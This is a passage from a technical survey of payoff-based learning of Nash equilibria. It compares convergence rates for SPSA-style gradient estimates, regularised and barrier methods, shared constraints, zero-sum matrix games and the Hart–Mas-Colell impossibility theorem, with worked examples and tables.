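The duopoly is an extreme case because its estimates are unbiased except near capacity limits. With one-measurement estimates and steps of 1/n, a calculation for large n gives a squared error of about 307/(δ²n) for the pivots. The squared error of the played outputs is larger by 2δ². The table shows the result after a million rounds for three fixed query radii.

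| Query radius δ | Squared error of pivots | Squared error of played outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.501 |
| 0.11 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| 0.05 | 0.123 | 0.128 |

Large trial moves are best if the firms only want to find the equilibrium and will then stop experimenting. If they also earn their profits from the trial moves, moves of about 0.11 are better. Bravo and colleagues argue that played actions are the right measure in a game because they determine what the players earn, whereas in optimisation the queries are only a means to a final answer.

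### Strong stability without monotonicity

The recursion uses only the pull toward x*. It does not need the inner product condition to hold between every pair of profiles, and Tatarenko and Kamgarpour prove rates for games in which that condition fails. One of their examples has three players with actions between −1 and 2. They write each player's cost as a¹a²a³ + (aⁱ)², so in terms of payoffs

u_i = −x_1x_2x_3 − x_i².

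Each payoff gradient is −2x_i minus the product of the other two actions, and all three are zero at (0, 0, 0). The inner product of v(x) with x is

−2(x_1² + x_2² + x_3²) − 3x_1x_2x_3.

The last term increases the inner product only when the product of the three actions is negative, which requires at least one negative action. That action has absolute value at most 1, so the product of all three is at most as large in absolute value as the product of the other two, which is at most half the sum of their squares. The inner product is therefore at most −½(x_1² + x_2² + x_3²), and the equilibrium is strongly stable with ν = 1/2.

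But the game is not monotone. When the actions change from (2, 1, 2) to (1.8, 1.4, 1.8), the payoff gradients change from (−6, −6, −6) to (−6.12, −6.04, −6.12). The inner product of the change in gradients with the change in actions is 0.032, but monotonicity requires it to be zero or less.

An equilibrium on the boundary can also be stable because the payoff gradients there point out of the action set. In another example of Tatarenko and Kamgarpour, two players choose actions between 0 and 1, and player i's payoff gradient is −x_i/2 + x_j/4 − 1/√(1 + x_i), where j is the other player. Both gradients are −1 at the equilibrium (0, 0) and about −0.96 at (1, 1). Because they are less negative at (1, 1), the game is not monotone between these two points. But the gradients are negative at both, and the equilibrium is strongly stable with ν = 1/4.

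For N players with d coordinates each, Gaussian trial moves and step sizes of c/n with c at least 1/ν, their theorem gives two rates for the squared error of the pivots:

- With one evaluation per update and δ_n proportional to n^(−1/4), the error is of order Nd/n^(1/2).
- With a synchronised second evaluation at the pivots and δ_n proportional to 1/n or smaller, it is of order N²d²/n.

The central step is to show that smoothing weakens the pull toward x* by at most order δ², which requires a twice differentiable game gradient. When Tatarenko and Kamgarpour estimate the effect of the bias, they bound the distance to equilibrium by a constant, as in the original proof for monotone games. Keeping the distance in the inequality would reduce that effect to order δ⁴, so under their assumptions the one-evaluation pivots can achieve a rate of n^(−2/3). For bounded trial moves, proving the n^(−1/2)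 rate requires only strong stability, bounded payoffs and Lipschitz gradients.

Their simulations of the three-player game converged with both kinds of feedback, and much faster with two evaluations. They used c = 1, although the theorem requires c to be at least 2 when ν is 1/2. Near the equilibrium, the product term is negligible and the pull is almost 2 per unit of distance, which may explain why the smaller steps were enough.

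Tatarenko and Kamgarpour note that, because Gaussian trial moves can leave the action set, the method is closer to offline learning, in which players can evaluate payoffs at actions they would never play. Keeping every trial move feasible requires shrinking the action sets and satisfying an additional balance between parameters.

### Why noise undoes the 1/n rate

Tatarenko and Kamgarpour assume exact payoffs. The variance of a two-evaluation estimate then stays bounded as δ shrinks, so the last term of the recursion is a constant times γ_n². Players can make the bias negligible by using very small trial moves, which leaves a squared error of order 1/n.

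With independent payoff noise, the variance is again of order 1/δ², even with two evaluations. The original trade-off therefore applies, and the played actions again converge at rate n^(−1/2), which agrees with the theorem of Li and colleagues for noisy synchronised estimates.

Players who kept the schedule for exact payoffs would do much worse. If the step size and query radius are both 1/n, the noise enters the pivot with weight γ_n/δ_n = 1 at every update. When each payoff has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two payoffs has a standard deviation of about 0.14. Each coordinate of the pivot then keeps jumping by roughly that amount while the pull toward equilibrium fades like 1/n, so the pivots never converge.

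The second evaluation still improves the constant. In the duopoly with steps of 1/n, the squared error of the played outputs after a million updates is about 0.050 with one-measurement estimates and the best fixed query radius. With two-sided estimates and noise of variance 1, it is about 0.0022. With exact payoffs and tiny trial moves, it would be about 0.0000064.

### Trial moves that adapt to the boundary

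Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Online Learning in Strongly Monotone Games with Bandit Feedback*, achieve the n^(−1/2) rate, up to logarithmic factors, with a different method. The method also gives a player some protection against opponents who do not use it. For any sequence of smooth and strongly concave payoff functions fixed in advance, the player's regret over T rounds is at most of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors. Regret is the total payoff of the best fixed action in hindsight minus what the player earned.

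The method uses a barrier, a convex function that grows to infinity at the boundary of the action set. For a firm whose output must lie between 0 and 12, one choice is −log x − log(12 − x). A trial move can be no larger than one over the square root of the barrier's second derivative at the pivot. This limit is about 3.6 at an output of 4 and just under 0.5 at an output of 0.5. Trial moves are therefore always feasible, and the player does not have to shift pivots or shrink the action set.

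With several coordinates, the trial points lie on an ellipsoid that is longer in directions where there is more room. Each round has five steps.

1. The player calculates the ellipsoid from the barrier's second derivatives at the pivot, plus a term that grows over time and makes the ellipsoid smaller.
2. The player draws a direction z from the unit sphere, and a matrix A turns it into a trial move Az on the ellipsoid.
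3. The player plays the pivot plus Az and receives a payoff u.
4. The gradient estimate is d·u·A⁻¹z, which divides by the length of the move in each direction.
5. The player updates the pivot by mirror descent, using the barrier and an additional quadratic term.

In the single-player version, the trial moves shrink to at most order T^(−1/4) by the end, which is also the order of the best query radius for the sphere method.

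The adaptation is valuable when the best action is on the boundary, because a small move inward then lowers the payoff to first order. Suppose firm 1 in the duopoly has capacity for 3 units and its rival produces 4.5. Firm 1's payoff gradient at capacity is 1.5, so keeping its pivot δ below capacity lowers its payoff by more than 1.5δ per round. With δ proportional to n^(−1/4), the firm's squared distance from the best output falls like n^(−1/2), but its loss in payoff falls only like n^(−1/4). For the sphere method, Lin and colleagues cite a regret bound that grows like T^(2/3), compared with √T for the barrier method.

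When all players in a strongly monotone game use the barrier method, the joint action converges at a rate of d/√T, up to logarithmic factors. Lin and colleagues call the method doubly optimal because its regret and convergence rate both have the best possible order. In their simulations of Cournot competition, auctions and a zero-sum game, it outperformed the sphere method. However, each player needs to know the strong concavity constant, and the update usually has no closed formula, so each round can take much longer to compute.

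### Constraints that players share

In all of these results, each player's feasible actions do not depend on what the others do. Suppose instead that the duopolists share a pipeline that carries at most 6 units of output. A generalized Nash equilibrium is a feasible profile at which no player can gain by switching to another action that the constraint still permits. Every division of the 6 units between the firms is such an equilibrium, since neither firm wants to produce less or has room to produce more.

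Researchers usually look for the variational equilibrium, at which all players face the same price for using the shared resource. In the example, each firm ships 3 units and the price is 3, because each firm's payoff gradient there is 3. *Convergence Rate of Payoff-based Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning* (Tatarenko and Kamgarpour, 2024) finds this equilibrium by adding a fictitious player who controls the price λ. The price rises when the players exceed the constraint and falls when there is spare capacity, but never below zero. Each real player subtracts the price times the excess from their payoff before estimating a gradient, so all of them must observe the excess and track the same price.

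The fictitious player's payoff is linear in λ, so nothing pulls the price toward its equilibrium value with a strength proportional to the distance. The enlarged game is monotone but not strongly monotone. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour therefore add a pull of −ελ to the price update. This moves the equilibrium. In the pipeline example, each firm would settle at about 3 + 1.5ε for small ε. The players can reach the true equilibrium only if ε shrinks, but if it shrinks too quickly, the price cannot keep up with the modified game's equilibrium as it moves.

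With step sizes proportional to n^(−g) and ε proportional to n^(−e), the squared error in the analysis has three main sources. Noise from the trial moves contributes a term of order n^(−g), the shift in the equilibrium one of order n^(−2e), and the lag behind the moving equilibrium one of order n^(−(2−2g−e)). The three orders are equal when g = 4/7 and e = 2/7, so the squared error of the pivots is of order n^(−4/7). The result assumes linear constraints, strong monotonicity of the original game, two synchronised evaluations of exact payoffs, and no individual limits on actions.

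*Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* adds limits on each player's own actions and one-evaluation feedback. In general, it bounds the squared shift by order ε instead of ε². The resulting rates are just short of n^(−1/4) with one evaluation and just short of n^(−1/2) with two. If the equilibrium lies in the interior of the players' own action sets, even if it also lies on the shared constraint, the rates improve to just short of n^(−4/15) with one evaluation and to n^(−4/7) with two. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour identify the loose bound on the shift as an obstacle to faster rates.

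The simulation in the 2024 paper shows how the advice to use very small trial moves can fail. The theorem allows trial moves with query radius n^(−s) for any s of at least 4/7. The method converged with s = 4/7 and s = 2, but with s = 10 it made almost no progress after about 50 updates. By then the trial moves are about 10^(−17), too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to resolve next to a number of size 1. Rounding probably caused the stall by making payoffs that should differ slightly come out equal, so even a simulation with "exact" payoffs has a little noise.

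### Lower bounds from optimisation

Maximising a strongly concave function is a strongly monotone game with one player, so no method can guarantee a faster rate for all strongly monotone games than the best possible rate for that problem. Lower bounds from optimisation also apply when N players share one payoff, because together they have no more information than one decision-maker who controls all their actions.

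Ohad Shamir published the most widely cited lower bounds in 2013. According to Lin and colleagues, no algorithm that sees only payoffs can guarantee that the error in its answer shrinks faster than d/√T for every smooth, strongly concave function, and regret, which depends on the payoffs collected along the way, must grow at least like d√T. Bravo and colleagues interpret the n^(−1/2) bound as applying to the time average of the points, and give this as a reason why their own rate for played actions was slower. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour cite a 2012 paper by Kevin Jamieson, Robert Nowak and Benjamin Recht for a lower bound of the same order in smooth, strongly convex optimisation with one evaluation.

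The limit on how fast played actions can converge comes from the regret bound. Near an interior maximum, the loss in payoff is within constant factors of the squared distance to the maximum, so regret is of the same order as the sum of the squared errors of the played actions. If the squared errors fell faster than n^(−1/2), their sum would grow more slowly than √T and violate the bound. The best possible rate for the squared error of played actions over this class of payoffs is therefore n^(−1/2).

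The bound on the final answer is consistent with the n^(−2/3) rate for pivots because it is a worst case over all payoffs with Lipschitz gradients, including some whose second derivatives change very sharply. A fixed limit on how quickly the second derivatives change excludes those payoffs and makes the faster rate possible.

Both kinds of bound also depend on noise. With exact payoffs, Huang and Hu's residual-feedback method achieves a rate close to 1/n with one new payoff per round. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour's theorem also assumes exact payoffs, so matching the lower bound does not show that their one-evaluation rate is the best possible in their setting.

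### The rates compared

All rates in the table are for squared error after n updates and omit the dependence on the number of players and coordinates. "Direct calculation" refers to the arguments above that are not published theorems. For the two-evaluation rates, each pair of evaluations counts as one update.

| Source | Main assumptions | Feedback per update | What converges | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
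| Bravo and colleagues | Strongly monotone, Lipschitz gradients | One payoff | Played actions | n^(−1/3) |
| Drusvyatskiy and colleagues | Strongly monotone, gradients and their derivatives Lipschitz | One payoff | Pivots and played actions | n^(−1/2) |
| Direct calculation | Strongly stable, Lipschitz gradients | One payoff | Pivots and played actions | n^(−1/2) |
| Direct calculation | Strongly stable, interior, bias of order δ² | One payoff, or two noisy payoffs | Pivots | n^(−2/3) |
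| Tatarenko and Kamgarpour | Strongly stable, twice differentiable gradients | One exact payoff | Pivots | n^(−1/2) |
| Tatarenko and Kamgarpour | Strongly stable, twice differentiable gradients | Two exact payoffs, synchronised | Pivots | n^(−1) |
| Lin and colleagues | Strongly monotone, Lipschitz gradients | One payoff | Joint action | n^(−1/2), up to logarithms |
| Tatarenko and Kamgarpour | Strongly monotone, shared linear constraints, no individual limits | Two exact payoffs, synchronised | Pivots | n^(−4/7) |
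| *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* | Strongly monotone, shared linear constraints, individual limits | One exact payoff | Pivots | Just short of n^(−1/4), or n^(−4/15) if interior to the individual limits |
| *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* | Strongly monotone, shared linear constraints, individual limits | Two exact payoffs, synchronised | Pivots | Just short of n^(−1/2), or n^(−4/7) if interior to the individual limits |

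## Zero-sum, potential and other games where strong stability fails

The rates for strongly stable equilibria depend on a pull toward equilibrium that grows with the distance from it. The game with payoffs

u_1 = x_1x_2 and u_2 = −x_1x_2

has no pull at all. Its game gradient is (x_2, −x_1) and its equilibrium is (0, 0). The inner product of v(x) with x is x_1x_2 − x_2x_1, which is zero at every profile, so the gradient always points at a right angle to the direction of the equilibrium. A game is merely monotone if the inner products in the definition of strict monotonicity are never positive but can be zero.

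### Why better estimates do not help

If both players know their gradients exactly and use step size γ, each joint step is perpendicular to the line from the equilibrium to their current position. By Pythagoras, the squared distance S_n from the equilibrium grows by a factor of 1 + γ² per round, so the players spiral outward.

With synchronised two-sided estimates, let P be the product Δ_1Δ_2 of the players' signs. The estimates are

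x_2 + Px_1 for player 1 and −x_1 − Px_2 for player 2.

P averages to zero, so both estimates are unbiased for any query radius. Putting them into the update gives

S_{n+1} = S_n + 2γP(x_1² − x_2²) + 2γ²(S_n + 2Px_1x_2),

and averaging over P leaves (1 + 2γ²)S_n. The scatter from the cross-gradients doubles the rate of growth. With γ = 0.1, the expected squared distance doubles in about 35 rounds, compared with 70 for exact gradients. One-measurement estimates are worse. From the profile (1, 1) with γ = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, one round raises the expected squared distance from 2 to 2.0204, compared with 2.0004 for two-sided estimates and 2.0002 for exact gradients.

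Shrinking the steps stops the growth in the players' distance from the equilibrium, but the players still do not converge to it. With steps of 1/n, the expected squared distance ends at about 9.6 times its initial value with two-sided estimates and 3.7 times with exact gradients. Whenever Σγ_n² is finite, the changes in the logarithm of S_n consist of mean-zero random terms and terms of order γ_n², and both have convergent sums. The distance therefore converges to a positive value with probability one, and the players circle the equilibrium forever because Σγ_n is infinite.

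Gradient play fails even with exact gradients, so better estimation cannot fix it. One standard correction is a look-ahead step, in which players move along the gradient, measure the gradient at the new point, and then update from the old point. In the bilinear game with exact gradients, each such update multiplies the squared distance to equilibrium by 1 − γ² + γ⁴, so the players spiral inward. Mertikopoulos and colleagues note that the correction can fail when gradients are random. If players make a fresh two-sided estimate at each of the two points, the noise cancels the benefit of looking ahead at order γ², and the expected squared distance is multiplied by 1 + 4γ⁴. Even with exact look-ahead gradients, steps of 1/n are too short to reach equilibrium, because the product of all the factors 1 − γ_n² + γ_n⁴ is then positive.

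### Adding a pull that fades

Players can instead create the missing pull themselves. In a regularised method, each player subtracts a small multiple of their own pivot from the gradient estimate:

X_{n+1} = X_n + γ_n(v̂_n − ε_nX_n).

In the bilinear game with two-sided estimates, the factor becomes 1 − 2γε + γ²(2 + ε²), so the expected squared distance shrinks if the pull ε is somewhat larger than the step size γ. With γ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it halves in about 385 rounds.

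The regularisation pulls the players toward zero, which happens to be the equilibrium here. In other games it shifts the point where the players settle. In matching pennies, each player chooses the probability of showing heads, and one of them wins if the coins match. Both probabilities are one half at the equilibrium, but about 0.545 and 0.446 at the regularised equilibrium with ε = 0.4. As with the multiplier for a shared constraint, the regularisation must therefore fade, but not too quickly.

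Tatarenko and Kamgarpour (2019) proved in *Learning Nash Equilibria in Monotone Games* that this works with one payoff per round and Gaussian trial moves. In their example of a valid schedule, the pull is proportional to n^(−1/27), so it still has 60% of its initial strength after a million rounds. The theorem assumes that payoffs grow at most linearly, so it does not cover x_1x_2 on the whole plane.

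Tatarenko and Kamgarpour (2020), in *Bandit Learning in Convex Non-Strictly Monotone Games*, replaced that assumption with a much weaker one for bounded action sets, and made every played action feasible. Each player draws a Gaussian move around the pivot, plays the nearest feasible action, and keeps the pivot in a slightly smaller set. Besides the conditions of Kiefer and Wolfowitz, the schedules must satisfy

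- Σγ_nε_n is infinite, so that the pull can cover any distance, and
- Σ(ε_n − ε_{n−1})²/(ε_n³γ_n) is finite, so that the resting point does not move too fast.

The smaller sets need their own conditions. For an interior equilibrium, exponents of 0.76 for the step size, 0.25 for the query radius and 0.23 for the pull satisfy all of them. The pull then falls to 4% of its initial strength after a million rounds. If the equilibrium may lie on the boundary, the paper's example uses a pull exponent of 0.14, which leaves 14% of the initial strength after the same number of rounds.

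The pivots then converge with probability one, and the played actions converge in probability. If there are several equilibria, the pull makes play converge to the one closest to zero. For example, with payoffs −x_1x_2 − x_i²/2 and actions between −1 and 1, every profile (a, −a) is an equilibrium, and the players converge to (0, 0). Tatarenko and Kamgarpour bound the players' regret but give no rate for the distance to equilibrium. Their later rate for shared constraints does not apply here, because it requires the original game to be strongly monotone.

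### Two regularisers

Dong, Wang and Yu (2024) sought a convergence rate in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback*. They use one payoff per round and the same kind of estimate as Lin and colleagues, with trial moves on an ellipsoid determined by a barrier function h. They add a second convex function p with less curvature than any player's cost. The update penalises movement away from the current pivot through both h and p, and the weight on p grows over time. For monotone games, trial moves shrink by a further factor of t^(−1/4), and the expected Bregman divergence of p between the pivots and equilibrium is of order T^(−1/4) after T rounds, up to logarithms.

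The theorem requires each player's cost to stay convex in their own action after subtracting κp, for some κ > 0, but its proof uses the stronger property that the whole game stays monotone after the subtraction. In the game with the line of equilibria (a, −a), p = x²/2 meets the stated condition but not the stronger one, and the theorem cannot hold for every equilibrium on the line because no sequence of pivots can converge to all of them. Even under the stronger condition, the bound measures distance only in directions where the game already has some curvature. If p is linear, as Dong and colleagues suggest for one example, its Bregman divergence is zero everywhere and the bound is trivial.

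The bilinear game has no curvature in either player's own action, so there is no useful p to subtract. For such games Dong and colleagues add curvature of strength T^(−1/6) and bound the expectation of

Σ_i ⟨v_i(x), x_i* − x_i⟩

by order T^(−1/6), again up to logarithms. In the game with payoffs ±x_1x_2 this quantity is zero at every profile, so a bound on it cannot tell the players whether they are near equilibrium.

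### Measuring convergence in zero-sum games

Most work on zero-sum games uses the duality gap, also called the exploitability gap. It is the total amount the two players could gain if each switched to a best reply to the other's current strategy. If actions in the bilinear game lie between −1 and 1, the gap is |x_1| + |x_2|. In this game, a gap of order t^(−1/4) means a squared error of order t^(−1/2).

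Many of these results concern matrix games, in which two players each choose probabilities for a finite list of actions, draw one action, and see only the payoff from that pair. The usual estimator is importance sampling rather than SPSA. Each player divides the payoff by the probability of the action drawn and assigns zero to all the others. This gives an unbiased estimate of every action's average payoff without any trial move around a pivot, but its variance grows without limit as a probability approaches zero.

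With ordinary learning algorithms of this kind, the average of the players' past strategies has a gap of order t^(−1/2), but their current strategies may keep cycling. Researchers therefore distinguish average-iterate convergence from last-iterate convergence, which concerns the current strategies.

Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Harder Path* that last-iterate convergence is slower when players do not see each other's actions. They consider games with two rows and two columns in which the column player should always mix equally, while the row player's best strategy depends on the sign of an unknown number e. When the column player mixes equally, both rows have the same average payoff whatever e is, so the row player learns nothing about e. If the column player departs from equal mixing by d, one row's average payoff shifts by 2de. Evidence about e grows in proportion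 to the sum of d²e² over the rounds, and the row player can identify the sign of e only once this sum is of order 1.

The best rate depends on what the players must guarantee. If the gap must be at most f in nearly every round, the column player's departure d can be at most of order f, and the row player must detect an e of about the same size. The evidence over T rounds is then of order Tf⁴, so f cannot be smaller than order T^(−1/4). If only the expected gap must be at most f, the column player can make a departure of order 1 with probability f. This raises the evidence to order Tf³, which permits a rate of T^(−1/3).

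Published lower bounds appear to disagree because they apply to different kinds of guarantee. Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems*, cite T^(−1/3), which is for the expected gap. Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, cite t^(−1/4), which is for a gap that holds with high probability. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) make this distinction explicit in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games...*. A difference in measure also explains why the 2025 paper by Fiegel and colleagues gives Dong's method a rate of only T^(−1/8) in matrix games. A divergence of order T^(−1/4) is roughly a squared distance, and the gap can be as large as the square root of that divergence.

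### Methods that reach the lower bounds

Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, convert average-iterate convergence into last-iterate convergence by having each player play the running average of the strategies a learning algorithm has proposed so far. Because payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, a player in round t can recover the payoffs against the opponent's newest proposal by subtracting t − 1 times the previous payoff vector from t times the current one. The method has to estimate these vectors from sampled actions, and the gap after T rounds is of order T^(−1/5) with high probability.

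One of the methods in *The Harder Path* attains the T^(−1/3) rate in expectation. Both players explore by running a standard importance-sampling algorithm in a shrinking fraction of rounds, and in the other rounds they play its current output. They have to explore in the same rounds, so they draw one shared random number at the start.

The 2026 method of Fiegel and colleagues needs no such agreement. It resembles the regularised update above, with steps proportional to t^(−3/4) and a pull proportional to t^(−1/4), apart from a logarithm. The pull comes from a log barrier, which keeps every probability above zero. Importance-sampling estimates stay bounded in the geometry of this barrier, even when a probability is small. With high probability, the gap is of order t^(−1/4), up to logarithms, at every round.

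They motivate the method with a simpler sketch for ordinary distance, which ignores constraints and assumes that the estimates are unbiased and have a bounded mean square. Importance sampling violates the bound on the mean square. In a bilinear game, synchronised two-sided SPSA with exact payoffs satisfies both assumptions as long as the pivots stay bounded. The same schedules therefore look promising for SPSA, though this is inferred from the sketch and is not a published theorem.

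Maiti and colleagues study bilinear games over general convex action sets, where players observe the exact payoff from the vectors they play. Their estimator resembles a one-sided difference. Within a phase, a player plays the current average in about half of the rounds and moves it a fraction λ toward a randomly chosen action in the rest. Subtracting 1 − λ times the average's payoff from the moved point's payoff and dividing by λ estimates the payoff of that action. The opponent's moves also shrink with λ, so their effect stays bounded after the division. Synchronised SPSA tolerates other players' trial moves for the same reason. A regression then combines the estimates. The gap is of order t^(−1/4) with high probability. This matches the lower bound for matrix games, but that bound assumes that players see payoffs from randomly drawn actions, so it does not prove the rate optimal here.

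The t^(−1/4) limit disappears when players see their opponents' actions. In the hard example, the row player could then learn each entry of the payoff table even while the column player mixes equally. Hait and colleagues show that playing the best strategy for the estimated table, with some uniform exploration, still gives only t^(−1/4). Their method instead solves an estimated game with a log barrier, about log t times in t rounds, and achieves t^(−1/2) with high probability. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) improves the dependence on the number of actions d, with a gap of order √(d/t) at every round.

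The table leaves out logarithmic factors. None of the methods in it is SPSA with random signs.

| Source | What players observe | Estimator | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, linear costs | Exact payoff of the played vectors | One measurement on an ellipsoid | Expected gap relative to x* | T^(−1/6) |
| Cai and colleagues | Payoff of sampled actions | Payoff vectors estimated in phases | Duality gap, high probability | T^(−1/5) |
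| Fiegel and colleagues, 2025 | Payoff of sampled actions | Importance sampling, shared timetable | Duality gap, expectation | T^(−1/3) |
| Fiegel and colleagues, 2026 | Payoff of sampled actions | Importance sampling | Duality gap, high probability | t^(−1/4) |
| Maiti and colleagues | Exact payoff of the played vectors | Scaled differences and regression | Duality gap, high probability | t^(−1/4) |
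| Hait and colleagues | Sampled payoff and opponent's action | Estimated payoff table | Duality gap, high probability | t^(−1/2) |
| Zhang | Sampled payoff and opponent's action | Corrected exponential weights | Duality gap, high probability | √(d/t) |

### The dampened gradient process

Games with several equilibria call for a different kind of result, since no single profile can attract play from everywhere. Bervoets, Bravo and Faure (2018), in *Learning with Minimal Information in Continuous Games*, proposed a one-sided scheme for players whose actions are nonnegative numbers. All players first play their pivots, then play the pivots plus δ_nΔ, with δ_n proportional to 1/n. Player i's update is

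X_{i,n+1} = X_{i,n} + X_{i,n}Δ_i[u_i(X_n + δ_nΔ) − u_i(X_n)].

The player does not divide the payoff difference by δ_n, so the update is the one-sided estimate multiplied by a step size of δ_nX_{i,n}. For duopolists with pivots of 3 and 4 and δ = 0.1, firm 1's output changes by −0.36, 1.5, 1.5 or −0.24, depending on the signs. The average change is 0.6, which is the product of δ, firm 1's output of 3 and its payoff gradient of 2.

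The factor X_{i,n} shrinks the steps near zero and helps keep actions positive. The process requires exact payoffs, like other processes whose step size and query radius are both of order 1/n. By the differential-equation method, its path follows dx_i/dt = x_iv_i(x).

Bervoets and colleagues prove convergence to a stable equilibrium in games with strategic complements, where a rise in one player's action never lowers another player's payoff gradient. Suppose that two players have payoff gradients

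v_i = 4x_j²/(3 + x_j²) − x_i.

Each player wants to do more when the other does more, and the game has equilibria at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 3). At (1, 1), a small joint increase raises each player's best reply by 1.5 times that increase, so play moves away. Near (3, 3), the best reply changes by only half as much as the actions do, so play returns. In such games, the players' actions typically rise together or fall together, which rules out the circling of the bilinear game.

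An ordinal potential is a function whose slope in each player's action has the same sign as that player's payoff gradient. This function never decreases along the dampened dynamics, and it stays constant only where every player has either a zero action or a zero gradient. If these rest points are isolated, a bounded path must converge to one of them. A rest point where some player has a zero action but a positive gradient is not an equilibrium, and play moves away from it because that player's action grows. Bervoets and colleagues say that play often converges in these games, a weaker claim than they make for strategic complements. They also find that in any game with isolated equilibria, play converges to a stable one with positive probability.

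Dampening does not stop the bilinear game from cycling. With the equilibrium moved to (1, 1), the payoffs are ±(x_1 − 1)(x_2 − 1), and the dynamics become the Lotka–Volterra predator–prey equations, whose solutions are closed loops. These payoffs are linear, and therefore concave, in each player's own action, so the process's convergence guarantee for "concave games" must require more than that.

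### Local attraction, sharp equilibria and cycles

Mertikopoulos and colleagues analyse general games by characterising the sets that a learning path can approach in the long run. If the path stays bounded and follows its continuous dynamics, its limit set is invariant under those dynamics and contains no smaller attractor. In potential games and some zero-sum games, the path therefore converges to equilibrium with probability one.

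In other games, only the local guarantee applies, and it covers equilibria x* at which ⟨v(x), x − x*⟩ is negative for nearby x. In the game with equilibria at 0, 1 and 3, (3, 3) has this property. In a finite game, a profile can have it only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium, at which every deviation makes the deviating player worse off. Mixed equilibria therefore never have it, because all strict equilibria are pure.

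Convergence is faster when moving away from equilibrium would lower each player's payoff to first order. If each duopolist can produce at most 3 units, each has a payoff gradient of 3 at the equilibrium (3, 3). Suppose each firm adds up its weighted gradient estimates and uses the feasible output closest to the total as its pivot. The total grows in proportion to Σγ_n, while the random errors accumulate more slowly under suitable schedules. After a finite number of rounds, the total stays above 3 and the pivot stays at exactly 3. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove this finite-time convergence for projection-based methods, and they allow a wider range of step sizes and query radii than for interior equilibria. The result covers only the pivots, because the firms keep making trial moves around them until δ reaches zero.

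They also recall that a small change to a bilinear game can leave gradient methods, with or without look-ahead, on a cycle that contains no equilibrium. A game built for this purpose makes the danger concrete. Let s = x_1² + x_2², and take the payoffs

u_1 = x_1x_2 − s + 3s²/4 − s³/6 and u_2 = −x_1x_2 − s + 3s²/4 − s³/6.

This game combines the zero-sum game with a shared payoff. Its only equilibrium is (0, 0). The inner product of v(x) with x is −s(1 − s)(2 − s), where s is the squared distance from the equilibrium. It is negative when s is below 1, positive between 1 and 2, and negative above 2. Players who start within distance 1 of the equilibrium tend to reach it, while those who start further out approach the circle of radius √2 and go round it indefinitely. SPSA with small steps follows the same paths with high probability, so good estimates, shrinking steps and a locally strongly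 stable equilibrium together do not ensure convergence.

### What the impossibility theorem covers

*Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) restates the 2003 theorem of Hart and Mas-Colell that no uncoupled rule in a certain class can avoid failures of this kind in all games. The rules are deterministic, continuously differentiable and run in continuous time, dx_i/dt = F_i(x), where F_i may depend on everyone's current strategies and on player i's own payoff function, but not on the other players' payoff functions. The theorem also requires the equilibrium to be hyperbolically stable, meaning that every eigenvalue of the dynamics' derivative matrix there has a negative real part. There are families of games, each game having a unique equilibrium, in which no such rule converges to equilibrium in every game.

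The proof uses three-player games in which player i's equilibrium strategy depends on numbers that appear only in the other players' payoffs. Changing those numbers moves only player i's strategy in the equilibrium and leaves the function F_i unchanged. Since F_i must be zero at each of these equilibria, its derivative with respect to player i's strategy is zero. The same holds for all three players, so the diagonal of the derivative matrix is zero. The matrix's eigenvalues therefore sum to zero and cannot all have negative real parts.

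The theorem allows players to see each other's strategies, which payoff-only learners cannot do. It applies to gradient play, the continuous limit of SPSA. It does not apply directly to random rules, rules with memory, or rules that change over time, such as those with a fading pull. It also does not rule out convergence in a restricted class of games, such as strictly monotone games. In a zero-sum game, a player who knows their own payoff function also knows the opponent's, so they would know the numbers that the proof assumes are hidden.

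A separate result from 2006 covers random rules. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) describes it as showing that no simple uncoupled dynamic guarantees that period-by-period play converges with probability one to a pure equilibrium in every generic game that has one. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) notes that Hart and Mas-Colell also constructed an uncoupled rule that does converge. Mertikopoulos and colleagues' statement that no deterministic or stochastic uncoupled rule converges in all games is therefore too broad without the conditions in the 2006 result.

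### Non-monotone games with quadratic costs

Players can escape the theorem by sharing information. *Learning Generalized Nash Equilibria in Non-Monotone Games with Quadratic Costs* (2025) does this for games in which each player's cost is quadratic and convex in their own action. Without constraints, the players jointly minimise

F(x) = ‖v(x)‖²,

the squared length of the game gradient, which is zero exactly at the equilibria. Because v is linear apart from a constant, F is convex even if the game is not monotone.

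In the earlier duopoly with payoffs x_i(12 − x_i − 3x_j), gradient play moves the firms from (2.3, 2.5) away from the equilibrium at 2.4 each. The derivatives of F at (2.3, 2.5) are −0.2 and 0.2, so descending F raises the smaller output and lowers the larger one. But the derivative of F with respect to firm 1's output is −4v_1 − 6v_2, which includes its rival's payoff gradient v_2, and firm 1 cannot estimate v_2 from its own payoffs.

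In each update, all players therefore make four synchronised plays.

1. They play the pivots plus and minus a random Gaussian move. From the two payoffs, each player calculates the slope of their cost along that move.
2. They shift the pivots by a second random move and repeat the two plays, which gives the slope at the shifted point.
3. Each player uses the change in the squared slope to estimate how the shift affects the length of their own payoff gradient.
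4. They send their results to an aggregator, which broadcasts the sums, and each player uses these to estimate their part of the gradient of F.

The full method also handles linear equality constraints that differ between players. Each player observes how much their own constraints are violated, keeps multipliers for them, and adds the squared violations to F. In each update, every player sends two numbers and receives two sums, but never reveals their cost function.

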